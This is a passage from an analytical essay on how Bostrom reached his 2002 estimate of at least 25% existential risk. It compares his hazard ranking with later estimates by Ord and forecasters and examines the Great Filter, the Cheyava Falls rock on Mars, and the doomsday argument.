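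The last four hazards are physics disasters, natural disease, an asteroid or comet, and runaway global warming. He says the physics disasters people have imagined, such as an accelerator experiment that creates a tiny black hole, seem impossible under our best theories, but that physicists keep discovering strange things. Runaway warming would involve a feedback like the one that may have heated Venus to about 450 °C, and he hopes technology would stop it in time.

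Bostrom's ranking of the hazards by probability hardly limits their total. Only the asteroid entry comes with a rate, which works out to a 0.02% chance per century of an impact by a body at least 1 km across. The chance of extinction is lower, because Bostrom thinks the body would probably have to be 3 to 10 km across. If the nine hazards ranked above asteroids were each only slightly more likely than 0.02%, all the bangs together would come to about 0.2% per century, but the same ranking is also consistent with a total of 90%.

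For the total to be at least 25%, the probabilities of the 23 entries must add up to at least 25%, so at least one entry must have a probability above 1%. Someone could therefore reach 25% without thinking any one scenario likely. But the number of entries depends on how Bostrom divided them. Nanotechnology appears twice among the bangs, and superintelligence appears among both the bangs and the shrieks, so giving every entry the same small probability would give these two extra weight.

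### Man-made and natural hazards

Bostrom argues that natural hazards seem unlikely to kill us in the next century or two, because our species has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. We have no such record for the new things that modern civilisation keeps doing. He concludes that the top risks in all four classes come from our own activities. The only significant exceptions he names are simulation shutdown, the unforeseen entries, asteroids and comets, and hostile aliens.

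He does not list natural disease among the exceptions, perhaps because he thinks travel, the food trade and city life have made a pandemic more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh groups natural pandemics with man-made threats for much the same reason.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), who used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. That would be a negligible part of 25%. The researcher Seth Baum has cautioned that the estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Bostrom bases his claim on particular hazards instead of the survival record because he worried that survivors would see a reassuring record however dangerous the past had been.

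The argument is good evidence that most of the risk is man-made, but it gives little evidence of how large the total risk is. Nearly all of the risk would be man-made even if the total were 0.5%. Bostrom writes that we have "no reason whatever not to think" that the products of civilisation will destroy us, but the lack of a reason to rule out a danger isn't evidence for it. That evidence has to come from the scenarios themselves, such as the mousepox virus and the arms race in nanotechnology.

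### How the ranking has aged

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave each hazard a probability, which Bostrom had not done. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses most of these estimates, and the table shows them beside Bostrom's order.

| Hazard | Bostrom's rank among the bangs | Ord's chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, misuse and accident | 1 and 6 | Part of a 1 in 50 that five hazards share |
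| Nuclear war | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | 4 | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered germ | 5 | 1 in 30 |
| Something unforeseen | 7 | 1 in 30, man-made hazards only |
| Physics disaster | 8 | Part of the same 1 in 50 |
| Natural disease | 9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Global warming | 11 | 1 in 1,000, for all climate change |

With 1 in 1,000 added for other environmental damage, these figures total 19%, or about 18% if the hazards are independent. Ord's own total is one in six, or 16.7%. Rounding or causes that the hazards share could explain the gap.

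Ord also says that each figure could easily be three times higher or lower. If all of them were off by that much in the same direction, the total would be as low as 6% or as high as 47%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes even that margin as surprisingly narrow for this subject.

Nanotechnology has lost the most prominence of the hazards Bostrom listed. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review mentions atomically precise manufacturing in a single sentence, as a technology theorised but not yet developed. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five of the biggest risks, including asteroids but not nanotechnology. The danger now looks less imminent than it did to Bostrom, though this doesn't refute his argument, which concerns what would happen if someone built the machines. The delay lowers the risk for this century, but it matters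 less to a probability with no deadline, because a machine built in 2150 could still kill everyone.

Bostrom's list doesn't mention "mirror bacteria", whose chemistry would be a mirror image of that of all existing life. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a 2024 call by leading biologists to halt research towards them. The biologists think such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. A self-copying organism without natural enemies would be close to the robots Bostrom feared from nanotechnology.

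Asteroids were already near the bottom of Bostrom's list, and surveys have since lowered the estimated risk. In 2002 astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially dangerous bodies. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they have now identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than 1 km across. Ord puts the chance that one hits Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000, about 24 times lower than the rate Bostrom quoted would give. The asteroids' paths have not changed, but astronomers now know most of them, so a well-informed person should think an impact less likely. Under either estimate, asteroids contribute a negligible part of the 25%.

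Nuclear war has dropped as well. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the world's arsenals have shrunk from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads to about 12,500. Climate modellers disagree about the effects of a war, and one team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

Artificial intelligence has moved from fourth to first, and it makes up more than half of Ord's total. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, with later figures), users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026. AI again accounted for more than half, about 3 of the 5 points.

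The computer scientist Yann LeCun, quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust, which would put nuclear war back above AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists were more pessimistic than generalists with strong forecasting records, most of all about AI. The two groups argued for four months, but neither persuaded the other much. A follow-up by the organisers, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the generalists by more. That is some reason to distrust the lower estimates of AI risk, though predicting a system's test scores is different from predicting whether it will be dangerous.

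The order also depends on what counts as a disaster. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that various calamities would each kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. It put war at 23%, natural pandemics at 22%, "the unexpected" at 21% and AI at 10%, in a list that also appears in *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*. Natural pandemics rank near the top because they have killed millions before. Killing everyone is much harder, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do it.

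### Whether the 25% still has support

How much the new ranking of hazards weakens the 25% figure depends on how Bostrom reached it. If he added up the hazards, a large part of the figure would have come from nanotechnology, and anyone who now thinks that danger is small would have to subtract that part. A higher estimate for AI could replace it, but that estimate would need separate evidence about AI.

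Ord's figures show how large the replacement would have to be. Without AI, the rest of his list comes to about 9% for the century. To bring the total up to 25%, the chance of existential catastrophe from AI would have to be about 18%, rather than the 10% he gives it. So a person who thinks the 25% applies to this century, and who agrees with Ord about everything else, disagrees with him mostly about AI. The 25% is easier to defend if it has no deadline.

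Alternatively, the number may have come from a more general belief that people will keep inventing things that could kill everyone, and that a single failure would be enough. The "something unforeseen" entries fit this reading. Changes in the ranking would then matter little to the estimate, because the named hazards would only be examples. But the number would rest on this belief alone, which gives no reason to choose 25% over 5%.

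Bostrom says that he weighed particular hazards together with general arguments, so the 25% probably rests on both. If so, it has lost some of the support it had in 2002, because the hazard he argued for in most detail now looks more remote. Other evidence, chiefly about AI, may have made up for the loss.

Bostrom listed superintelligence under two classes, so he may have given it more weight overall than fourth place suggests. Including it reflects well on his judgment about which hazards to study. It is weaker evidence that his total was right, because a list of 23 entries, four of them for things nobody had thought of, was likely to include whatever people later feared most.

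## What did the Great Filter contribute?

Bostrom's indirect method begins with the fact that nobody has seen any sign of life beyond Earth. This is puzzling because our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and many planetary systems are much older than ours. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) estimates that self-copying probes moving at 1% of the speed of light could settle every planet in the galaxy in about twenty million years. If civilisations able to build such probes were common, a probe should have arrived long ago. The puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

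### Hanson's argument

Bostrom took the next step in his argument from Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998). Hanson observes that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach. He expects the same of our descendants, and gives them a better than one in a thousand chance of expanding across the galaxy and beyond within a million years. Only a few of them would need to be willing to go. We would notice such an expansion, because colonists would dismantle asteroids or surround stars with solar collectors. Astronomers see no such activity, and they can explain what they do see by ordinary physical processes.

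Hanson concludes that none of the roughly billion trillion stars in our past universe has produced such an expansion. He lists nine steps on the way to one:

- the right star system
- a molecule that copies itself
- simple cells
- complex cells
- sexual reproduction
- multicellular life
- tool-using animals with big brains
- our present stage
- the expansion itself

At least one of these steps must be extremely improbable, and he calls this obstacle the Great Filter. Biologists have plausible accounts in which the past steps are fairly easy, and technological optimists have a plausible account in which the last one is easy too, but these accounts can't all be right.

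Our risk depends on where the filter lies. Let *p* be the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours, and *q* the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand visibly. There are 10²¹ stars and we see no such expansion, so *p* × *q* is probably not much more than 1 in 10²¹. If *p* alone is that small, the lack of visible expansion is no surprise even if *q* is close to 100%. If *p* is one in a million, *q* can be only about 1 in 10¹⁵, and we will almost certainly fail to expand. We have already got past *p*, so only a filter ahead of us raises our risk. In a mailing-list post of September 1996, Hanson described the extreme case, where the whole filter lies ahead and our chance of starting a wave of colonisation is 1 in 10²⁰.

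Even if most of the filter is behind us, we could still face a high risk of disaster. Hanson pointed out that if only one in a million worlds at our stage avoided destruction, most of the filter would still be unexplained. In one illustration he spread the filter over eleven steps, with an average 1% chance of passing each, which would leave us a 99% chance of destroying ourselves soon or permanently banning colonisation. He did not offer this as a forecast, and he thought most of the filter probably lay in the biological steps.

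With a 25% risk of disaster, three in four civilisations would survive, which would do almost nothing to explain why none of a billion trillion stars has produced a visible one. The absence of visible civilisations is about equally compatible with a future risk of 5%, 25% or 90%, as long as some earlier step is hard enough. This is the main reason the argument can't produce a figure like Bostrom's.

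A filter ahead of us also need not be a disaster. Hanson considers the possibility that travel between the stars is effectively impossible, in which case we might have a good chance of surviving but would never go far. A humanity that flourished for a billion years around the Sun would be as invisible from a distance as one that had died out. It would be odd to say that the surviving humanity had lost its potential, since it could never have left.

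### Hard steps

Hanson's reasons for placing much of the filter in the past include an idea from the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter noticed in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. It would be a coincidence if the time it usually takes matched the life of a star. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer, so most planets don't last long enough, and in the rare cases where intelligent life does evolve, it tends to appear late. In this theory, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the time available.

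Hanson uses locks to illustrate what successes should look like. Suppose someone has an hour to open five locks by guessing. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so the easiest takes about 0.01 hours on average and the hardest about 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five locks open within the hour, the two easiest take about their usual time, but the fourth and fifth take about 14 minutes each, although the fifth is ten times harder. About 14 minutes are also left at the end.

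The hard steps of evolution should likewise be spaced roughly evenly through the fossil record, and Hanson found that the major changes were. After allowing for complications, he guessed there had been seven to nine hard steps. This timing is some evidence that part of the filter lies behind us. But it can't show how large that part is because, as with the locks, a very hard step takes no longer than a moderately hard one when it succeeds.

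### Bostrom's verdict

In 2002, Bostrom accepts that there must be at least one Great Filter, and writes that if it isn't in our past, "we must fear it in our (near) future". He says that, luckily, what biologists know is consistent with a past filter. The candidates he considers plausible are the first self-replicators, the change from simple to complex cells, oxygen breathing and sexual reproduction. He concludes that, given current knowledge of evolution, such arguments "cannot tell us very much" about our chances of reaching posthumanity and offer "subtle hints" at most, without saying whether the hints are good or bad.

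Bostrom lists oxygen breathing as a candidate in the main text, though his footnote weakens the case for it. He chose the candidates mainly because they took a very long time, but he adds in the footnote that a slow step is not always an improbable one. Oxygen breathing was no use until there was oxygen to breathe, and early organisms needed hundreds of millions of years to produce enough of it. He says that process was "virtually guaranteed" to finish eventually, so it would be a mistake to infer that oxygen breathing was hugely difficult.

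Given the verdict, the Great Filter probably did little to produce the 25%. It may have had some influence, since it was one of the general arguments Bostrom weighed, but a reader who rejected it entirely would have little reason to lower the figure.

### Why life elsewhere would be bad news

According to Bostrom, the position would change dramatically for the worse if we found traces of life that had evolved independently on another planet, because each such find would remove a place in our past where the filter could have been. Finding multicellular organisms would be "especially depressing".

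An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose someone is sure that there is one Great Filter, and gives a 45% chance that it is the origin of life, 35% that it lies between the origin of life and multicellular life, 10% that it lies between multicellular life and us, and 10% that it is ahead of us. Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the first possibility. If the other three are equally compatible with the find, their combined 55% scales up to 100%, and the chance that the filter is ahead becomes 10/55, or about 18%. Finding independent multicellular life would rule out the first two possibilities and raise that chance to 10/20, or 50%.

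The last row of the table converts this into a total risk, assuming that disaster is certain if the filter is ahead of us and that the risk is 15% if it is behind us. The column for a lifeless Mars uses an assumed 50% chance that Mars would have developed life if life starts easily.

| Where the filter lies | Before any find | Mars was always lifeless | Independent microbes | Independent multicellular life |
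|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 45% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| From there to multicellular life | 35% | 24% | 64% | 0% |
| From there to us | 10% | 7% | 18% | 50% |
| Ahead of us | 10% | 7% | 18% | 50% |
| Total risk of disaster | 23.5% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 57.5% |

Someone with these beliefs would start with an estimate just below Bostrom's 25% and raise it above 25% if scientists confirmed microbes that had originated independently of life on Earth. The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. If the chance that the filter is ahead had started at 1%, with the difference added to the chance that it lies at the origin of life, finding the microbes would raise the first chance only to about 2%. As Bostrom points out, biologists don't know enough to supply the starting numbers.

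In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom expanded the few sentences of 2002 into an essay for *MIT Technology Review*. He hoped that probes would find Mars completely sterile, and wrote that the fossil of a vertebrate-like creature would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover. He also proposed that a past step that might be the filter should have happened only once and should have taken a long time after its prerequisites were in place. The second test deals with the problem in his 2002 footnote, and he no longer lists oxygen breathing as a candidate. The change from simple to complex cells passes both tests, since it took about 1.8 billion years and happened once, as far as anyone knows.

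Bostrom is also stricter in the essay about what could be a filter ahead of us. The hazard must destroy virtually every civilisation that reaches our stage, so a significant chance of destroying humanity isn't enough. Asteroids don't qualify because some civilisations would be lucky. A social collapse that lasts a thousand years doesn't qualify either, because a civilisation could recover many times and still reach us. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster.

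Unlike most of the hazards behind the 25%, a Great Filter ahead of us would have to stop nearly every civilization like ours. Someone might think that an engineered germ has a 5% chance of ending humanity without believing that germs have ended everyone else. Bostrom had no new observation to report in his 2008 essay, so it doesn't change an estimate like the one from 2002, which combined particular hazards with general arguments. He did argue that the estimate should rise if we find life that arose independently, and fall slightly if a thorough search finds none.

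### Is the silence surprising?

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argued that our failure to detect other civilisations should not surprise us much. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed. They started from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. People usually use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how uncertain the guesses are.

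"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example in which the chance of a civilisation at any one star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for each, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

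The real uncertainty is far greater, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues allowed the rate at which life begins to vary over about 200 orders of magnitude. Before taking into account the lack of any sign of other civilizations, they got a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking it into account raised the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on how much weight one gives to the absence of visible settlement.

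They then asked which factors we should revise down given the silence. Nearly all of the change is in the estimate for the origin of life, because that is the most uncertain factor. Their median estimate for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their median estimate for the lifespan of a civilisation fell by a factor of at most about two. They conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

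This lowers a 2002-style estimate if the risk of a filter ahead made up much of it. In the invented example, cutting the chance of a filter ahead from 10% to 1% would lower the total from 23.5% to about 16%. Bostrom had given the argument little weight, so his 25% would hardly change. The reassurance also depends on our uncertainty about the past steps. Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusion could fail if that uncertainty were less than seven orders of magnitude, and finding independent life on Mars would remove most of the uncertainty about how life begins.

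### An argument for a late filter

Katja Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), came to a much darker conclusion. It applies three rival principles for reasoning about one's own place in the world. One of them, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to a possible world the more people it contains who could be you, given what you know. Very few planets ever reach our stage if the filter lies behind us, but a great many do if it lies ahead, and nearly all of those fail afterwards. A world with the filter ahead therefore contains far more people in our position, so the principle favours it.

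The effect can be enormous. Suppose that a filter behind us would leave one civilisation at our stage and a filter ahead would leave a million. Someone who began with a 10% chance that the filter was ahead would multiply the odds by a million and end up above 99.99%. Hanson accepted the inference in his blog post *Very Bad News*, writing that Grace had shown that, "given a great filter, self-indication implies doom".

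Grace found that all three principles make extinction more likely, although one of them, the self-sampling assumption, gives different results under some conditions. She also says that the principles are contentious and that at most one is correct. For someone who accepts self-indication, the argument raises an estimate like Bostrom's so far that 25% looks much too low. It also removes most of the reassurance in Sandberg and colleagues' work, because self-indication favors worlds where life is common, which have more people like us.

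But self-indication favours any world with many civilisations at our stage, including worlds where they survive and never become visible. If travel between the stars is impossible, there could be millions of civilisations like ours that survive without ever leaving their home systems. The step from "most civilisations like ours never expand" to "most are destroyed" therefore needs a separate argument. Someone who rejects self-indication has no reason to change the estimate.

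### Were the hard steps hard?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenged the other half of Hanson's argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They suggested that there may have been no hard steps. Human beings may have appeared late because each new kind of life had to wait until changes in the oceans and the atmosphere made it possible. This extends Bostrom's point about oxygen breathing to the whole of evolution.

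Mills and colleagues concede that the older hard-steps theory fits the record quite well. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These come about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest. But people mainly think these steps improbable because each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues argue that there could be other reasons for that. Earlier writers had suggested, for example, that several lineages might have acquired a trait and all but one died out. Mills and colleagues say that they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps theory but have not falsified it.

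In theory, the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable should be about equal to the time between hard steps, so it gives a rough check on Hanson's count. Hanson expected about 0.3 billion years to remain, about the same as the gap between his steps. The models that Mills and colleagues cite give 1.0 to 1.9 billion years for the biosphere, or at least for land plants, and this fits two to five hard steps better than nine. One planet can't settle the number, but fewer hard steps would leave fewer places in the past for the filter.

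If Mills and colleagues are right, a 2002-style estimate should go up, because several candidates Bostrom found reassuring would no longer be improbable. The rise would be smaller if planets that stay habitable long enough for all these changes are rare, since that rarity would itself be a filter behind us. Mills and colleagues also note that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by their failure to find any, because they have searched so little of the sky. That objection works well against arguments from a lack of radio signals, but it is weaker against Hanson, who argues from the absence of colonists in our own solar system.

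### The rock on Mars

In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from a reddish mudstone called Cheyava Falls, in a dried-up river valley on Mars. The rock has pale spots with dark edges, like a leopard's, and similar marks on Earth can come from microbes. Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues described it in *Nature* in September 2025 (*Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*). Scientists call it a potential biosignature, meaning it may have a biological origin but they need more evidence to tell.

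Later work has not settled the question. In the summer of 2026 some of the same scientists published a closer study of the carbon in the rock. The carbon resembles both carbon from living things on Earth and carbon that forms without life, including the kind in meteorites. Kyle Uckert, who co-led the study, told reporters that it did not "push the needle any further" towards either explanation (Geo News, *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars*, 2026). A separate analysis of long carbon molecules found by another rover, Curiosity, concluded that known non-biological processes could not fully explain them, but the scientists did not claim proof of life (Live Science, *Giant string of organic molecules on Mars*).

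An answer probably requires laboratories on Earth, and the sample is still on Mars. Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) reports that estimates of the cost of bringing the samples back reached 11 billion dollars, with a return only around 2040, and that NASA's 2026 budget proposal indicated the programme would end.

Even a confirmed Martian microbe would be bad news only if its ancestors had arisen separately from ours. Hanson made this point in 1998, when another claim about microbes on Mars was still recent. He wrote that if life began on one planet and travelled to the other, we would not know much more than before.

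For now, the rock should raise a 2002-style estimate only slightly. In the invented example, Mars had a 27.5% chance of once having had life of its own. If the leopard spots raised that to 35%, the chance that the filter is ahead would rise from 10% to 10.8%, and the total risk from 23.5% to 24.2%.

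## What did the doomsday argument and related reasoning contribute?

The Great Filter argument starts from the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial civilizations. Bostrom's other indirect arguments start from when the people doing the reasoning live, what sort of minds they have, and which stories they grew up with. The doomsday argument, the most alarming of these, could easily have led him to a probability far above 25%, but he declined to use it.

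By 2002, Bostrom had taken the doomsday argument seriously for years. In *The Doomsday argument* (1997), a post to an internet mailing list, he called it "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view". Transhumanists hope for a long future with a great many people, and the argument implies that such a future is much less likely than it looks.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose one urn holds ten balls, numbered from 1 to 10, and another holds a million, numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the probability that the ball came from the small urn rises from 50% to 99.999%.

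The doomsday argument treats a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births, like the number on a ball drawn at random from an urn. For people alive at the start of this century, the rank is about 60 billion. In *Anthropic Bias*, a book about observation selection effects, Bostrom (2002) compares two possible totals for all the humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose that, before thinking about birth rank, someone looks at the hazards we face and gives the smaller total a prior probability of 5% and the larger one 95%.

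A rank of 60 billion fits both totals. But if a birth rank is like a random draw, the chance of getting exactly this one is 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion under the larger. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of the smaller total as

(0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 98%

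Any rank that fits both totals gives the same answer. Because one total is 1,000 times the other, the odds on the smaller total increase by a factor of 1,000, from 1:19 to 1,000:19.

This is John Leslie's version of the argument. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a cruder version that leaves out prior probabilities. Gott assumed that we see a thing at a random moment in its lifetime. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, so his rule gave a 95% chance that it would last between about ten weeks and 312 years more. It lasted another 20 years. For humanity, the same rule gives a 95% chance of between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion further births.

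Bostrom rejects Gott's version of the doomsday argument because it leaves out everything else we know. He imagines a terrorist with explosives in his truck who plans to blow up Stonehenge that night. It would be silly for the terrorist to forecast the monument's future from its age. Leslie's version doesn't have this fault, so it is the version that needs an answer.

### Why it is hard to dismiss

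Most people who hear the doomsday argument think it must contain a mistake, but they disagree about what the mistake is. In the chapter *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom writes that he has met over a hundred objections, many of which contradict each other. The book lists among the argument's supporters the philosophers J.J.C. Smart and Michael Lockwood, and Brandon Carter, who thought of it first but never published it. In *The doomsday argument*, Bostrom (2008) still wrote that nobody had found a simple or trivial flaw.

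An obvious objection to the doomsday argument is that it seems odd to treat our birth rank as random, like a draw from an urn. Our genes come from our parents, so none of us could have been born in another century. Leslie answered this with a thought experiment, which Bostrom repeats with approval in his 1999 *Mind* article, *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*.

In the thought experiment, someone plans to raise three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You learn that you are one of them and that you are female, but not which century you are in. You should bet that the larger group is female, because if everyone bets that the larger group shares their own sex, five thousand people win and three lose. Refusing this bet on the ground that your genes made you female in any case would mean giving up a nearly certain win.

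Leslie's supporters can also argue that if every human who ever lives guesses that he or she is not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% will be right, however many humans there turn out to be. A Stone Age hunter would have guessed wrong, but a good method can still give a few people the wrong answer.

These are strong points, but neither quite settles our own case. In Leslie's experiment there are 5,003 people whichever sex forms the large batch. In the doomsday argument the two possibilities differ in how many people ever exist, and Bostrom found that this kind of reasoning gives paradoxical results only when that number varies. So a person can make Leslie's bet and still doubt the doomsday argument.

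The success rate has a similar weakness, because we already know roughly our birth rank. Imagine a hundred civilisations, of which five stop at 200 billion people and the other 95 go on to 200 trillion. Each contains one person with exactly our rank. If all hundred guess that their civilisation is small, only five are right. The method's high success rate comes from people born much later than us. A defender of the argument can reply that there may be only one civilisation, and so no group of a hundred to count, which means the objection depends on whether other civilisations exist.

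### Who belongs in the draw?

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom grants that the doomsday argument may be sound in theory. But he says that our situation does not meet some of the conditions for using it, and that "applying it to our actual case would be a mistake". He gives no reasons in that paper and refers the reader to the *Mind* article and to "Anthropic Bias".

One condition is that there are no outsiders, meaning people who belong in the draw but whom the reasoning ignores. In an example from the *Mind* article, we know of a million small civilisations, with 200 billion people each, and a million large ones, with 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of these civilisations, but we don't know whether it is small or large.

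Suppose again that the hazards alone suggest a 5% chance that ours is small. Nearly everyone lives in a large civilisation, so finding yourself in this one cuts the chance that it is small to about 1 in 19,000. But you are also among its first 200 billion people, which is certain if it is small and has a chance of only 1 in 1,000 if it is large. This raises the chance that it is small back to exactly 5%, so with these outsiders included, the doomsday argument does not change the estimate.

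This doesn't help much, because nobody knows whether other civilisations exist or what proportion of civilisations are small. "Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument" concedes that merely suspecting that aliens exist does not weaken the argument. Anyone who accepted the argument would then have to conclude that more civilisations stay small than we had thought. The forum post *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* draws this conclusion and predicts that a typical civilisation will have little more than 100 to 200 billion members in total.

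The other condition concerns the reference class, the group from which a person should think of themselves as a random draw. This group could be all humans, all conscious beings, or everyone able to understand the doomsday argument. In 1999 Bostrom called choosing this group a serious, unsolved problem for anyone who accepts the argument.

Some choices of reference class are plainly wrong. A class that included rocks would be too wide, and a class of people born on the day you were born or later would be too narrow, because you would be among its first members and would have to expect humanity to end at any moment. Leslie thought people could choose whichever class suited their question, as long as they adjusted their priors to match. Bostrom replies that the prior is supposed to express what we know about the hazards, and that the same prior gives different answers for different classes.

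He illustrates this with the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA, assuming that this class will die out when humanity does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans will total 70 billion if we die out by 2100 and 700 billion if we don't, and that people who know about Crick and Watson will total 5 billion or 500 billion respectively. Someone who starts with a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 ends up at 77% when counting all humans and 97% when counting only those who know about Crick and Watson. These can't both be right, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which class to use.

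Bostrom's own answer relies on another thought experiment, in which a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads it makes two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it makes only the one with the black beard. Each person spends an hour in the dark and an hour with the lights on, when he can see his beard in a mirror. The black-bearded person is in our position, because he exists either way. The white-bearded one is like the people of the far future, who exist only if humanity lasts.

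Suppose the black-bearded person, with the lights on, treats his present hour as a random draw from all the hours that anyone in the experiment lives through. If the coin landed heads, there are four such hours, and in one of them somebody knows that he has a black beard. If it landed tails, there are two, and in one of them somebody knows this. The evidence is twice as likely on tails, so he should give tails a probability of two thirds. This is a small-scale version of the doomsday argument, in which the evidence makes the world with fewer people more probable.

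But he could compare himself only with people who know that they have a black beard. Then he would be certain to find a black beard whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at one half. Bostrom argues that this is a reasonable choice, because a person who has seen his beard knows something that a person who hasn't seen his does not. In the same way, people alive now don't have to treat themselves as a random draw from a group that includes everybody born thousands of years from now.

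Bostrom can't let people narrow the reference class as far as they like. If one theory implies that there are two black-bearded people and one white-bearded person, and a rival theory implies the reverse, someone with a black beard should favour the first by two to one. But if his reference class contained only people with exactly his own experience, he would have no reason to, because both theories imply that somebody has that experience. Scientists would have the same trouble testing theories of a universe so big that every possible observation happens somewhere.

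The right class therefore lies between these extremes, and Bostrom thinks the choice is partly subjective. This makes his position in the book a little weaker than the word "mistake" suggests. He writes there that the argument "ultimately fails", but also that it is "inconclusive", and his theory explains more clearly why a person may reject the argument than why everyone must. Leslie was willing to accept the paradoxes that come with the widest class, and someone who agrees with him would have a reason to put the risk well above what the hazards alone suggest. Others have since tried to avoid the problem. *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, for example, drops the classes altogether.

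The self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more people like you, would cancel the doomsday argument. Your existence would make a species of 200 trillion 1,000 times more likely relative to one of 200 billion, and your early birth rank would make it 1,000 times less likely, leaving the prior unchanged. *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2003) rejects this solution but still finds the doomsday argument inconclusive. Accepting the assumption would not remove all grounds for pessimism, since it also led Katja Grace to expect a Great Filter ahead of us.

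### Could the 25% have come from it?

With Bostrom's two totals, the doomsday argument multiplies the odds of disaster by 1,000. Someone who used it and finished at 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3, must therefore have started at odds of 1 to 3,000. That would be a strangely low starting point for Bostrom, whose 2002 paper describes even 1% as "much smaller" than what he believes. If he had started at 25%, the argument would have raised his estimate to 99.7%.

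This arithmetic isn't decisive. The 25% is only a minimum, so a final answer of 98% would also be consistent with it. The result also depends on how far apart the two totals are. Totals of 200 billion and 2 trillion multiply the odds by only ten, so a person could reach 25% from an ordinary prior of about 3%. According to the *Mind* article, Leslie's own prior for extinction within 200 years, based on the hazards alone, was about 5%.

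Bostrom's rejection of the doomsday argument for our own case is better evidence. In "Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument", he writes that the prior can only come from an assessment of the actual threats to human survival, and that it is the same for people who accept the argument and people who don't. A footnote refers readers to a 2002 work of his, which must be "Existential Risks", for his views on the most likely ways humanity might go extinct and what to do about them. So he seems to have regarded that paper as a source for the prior.

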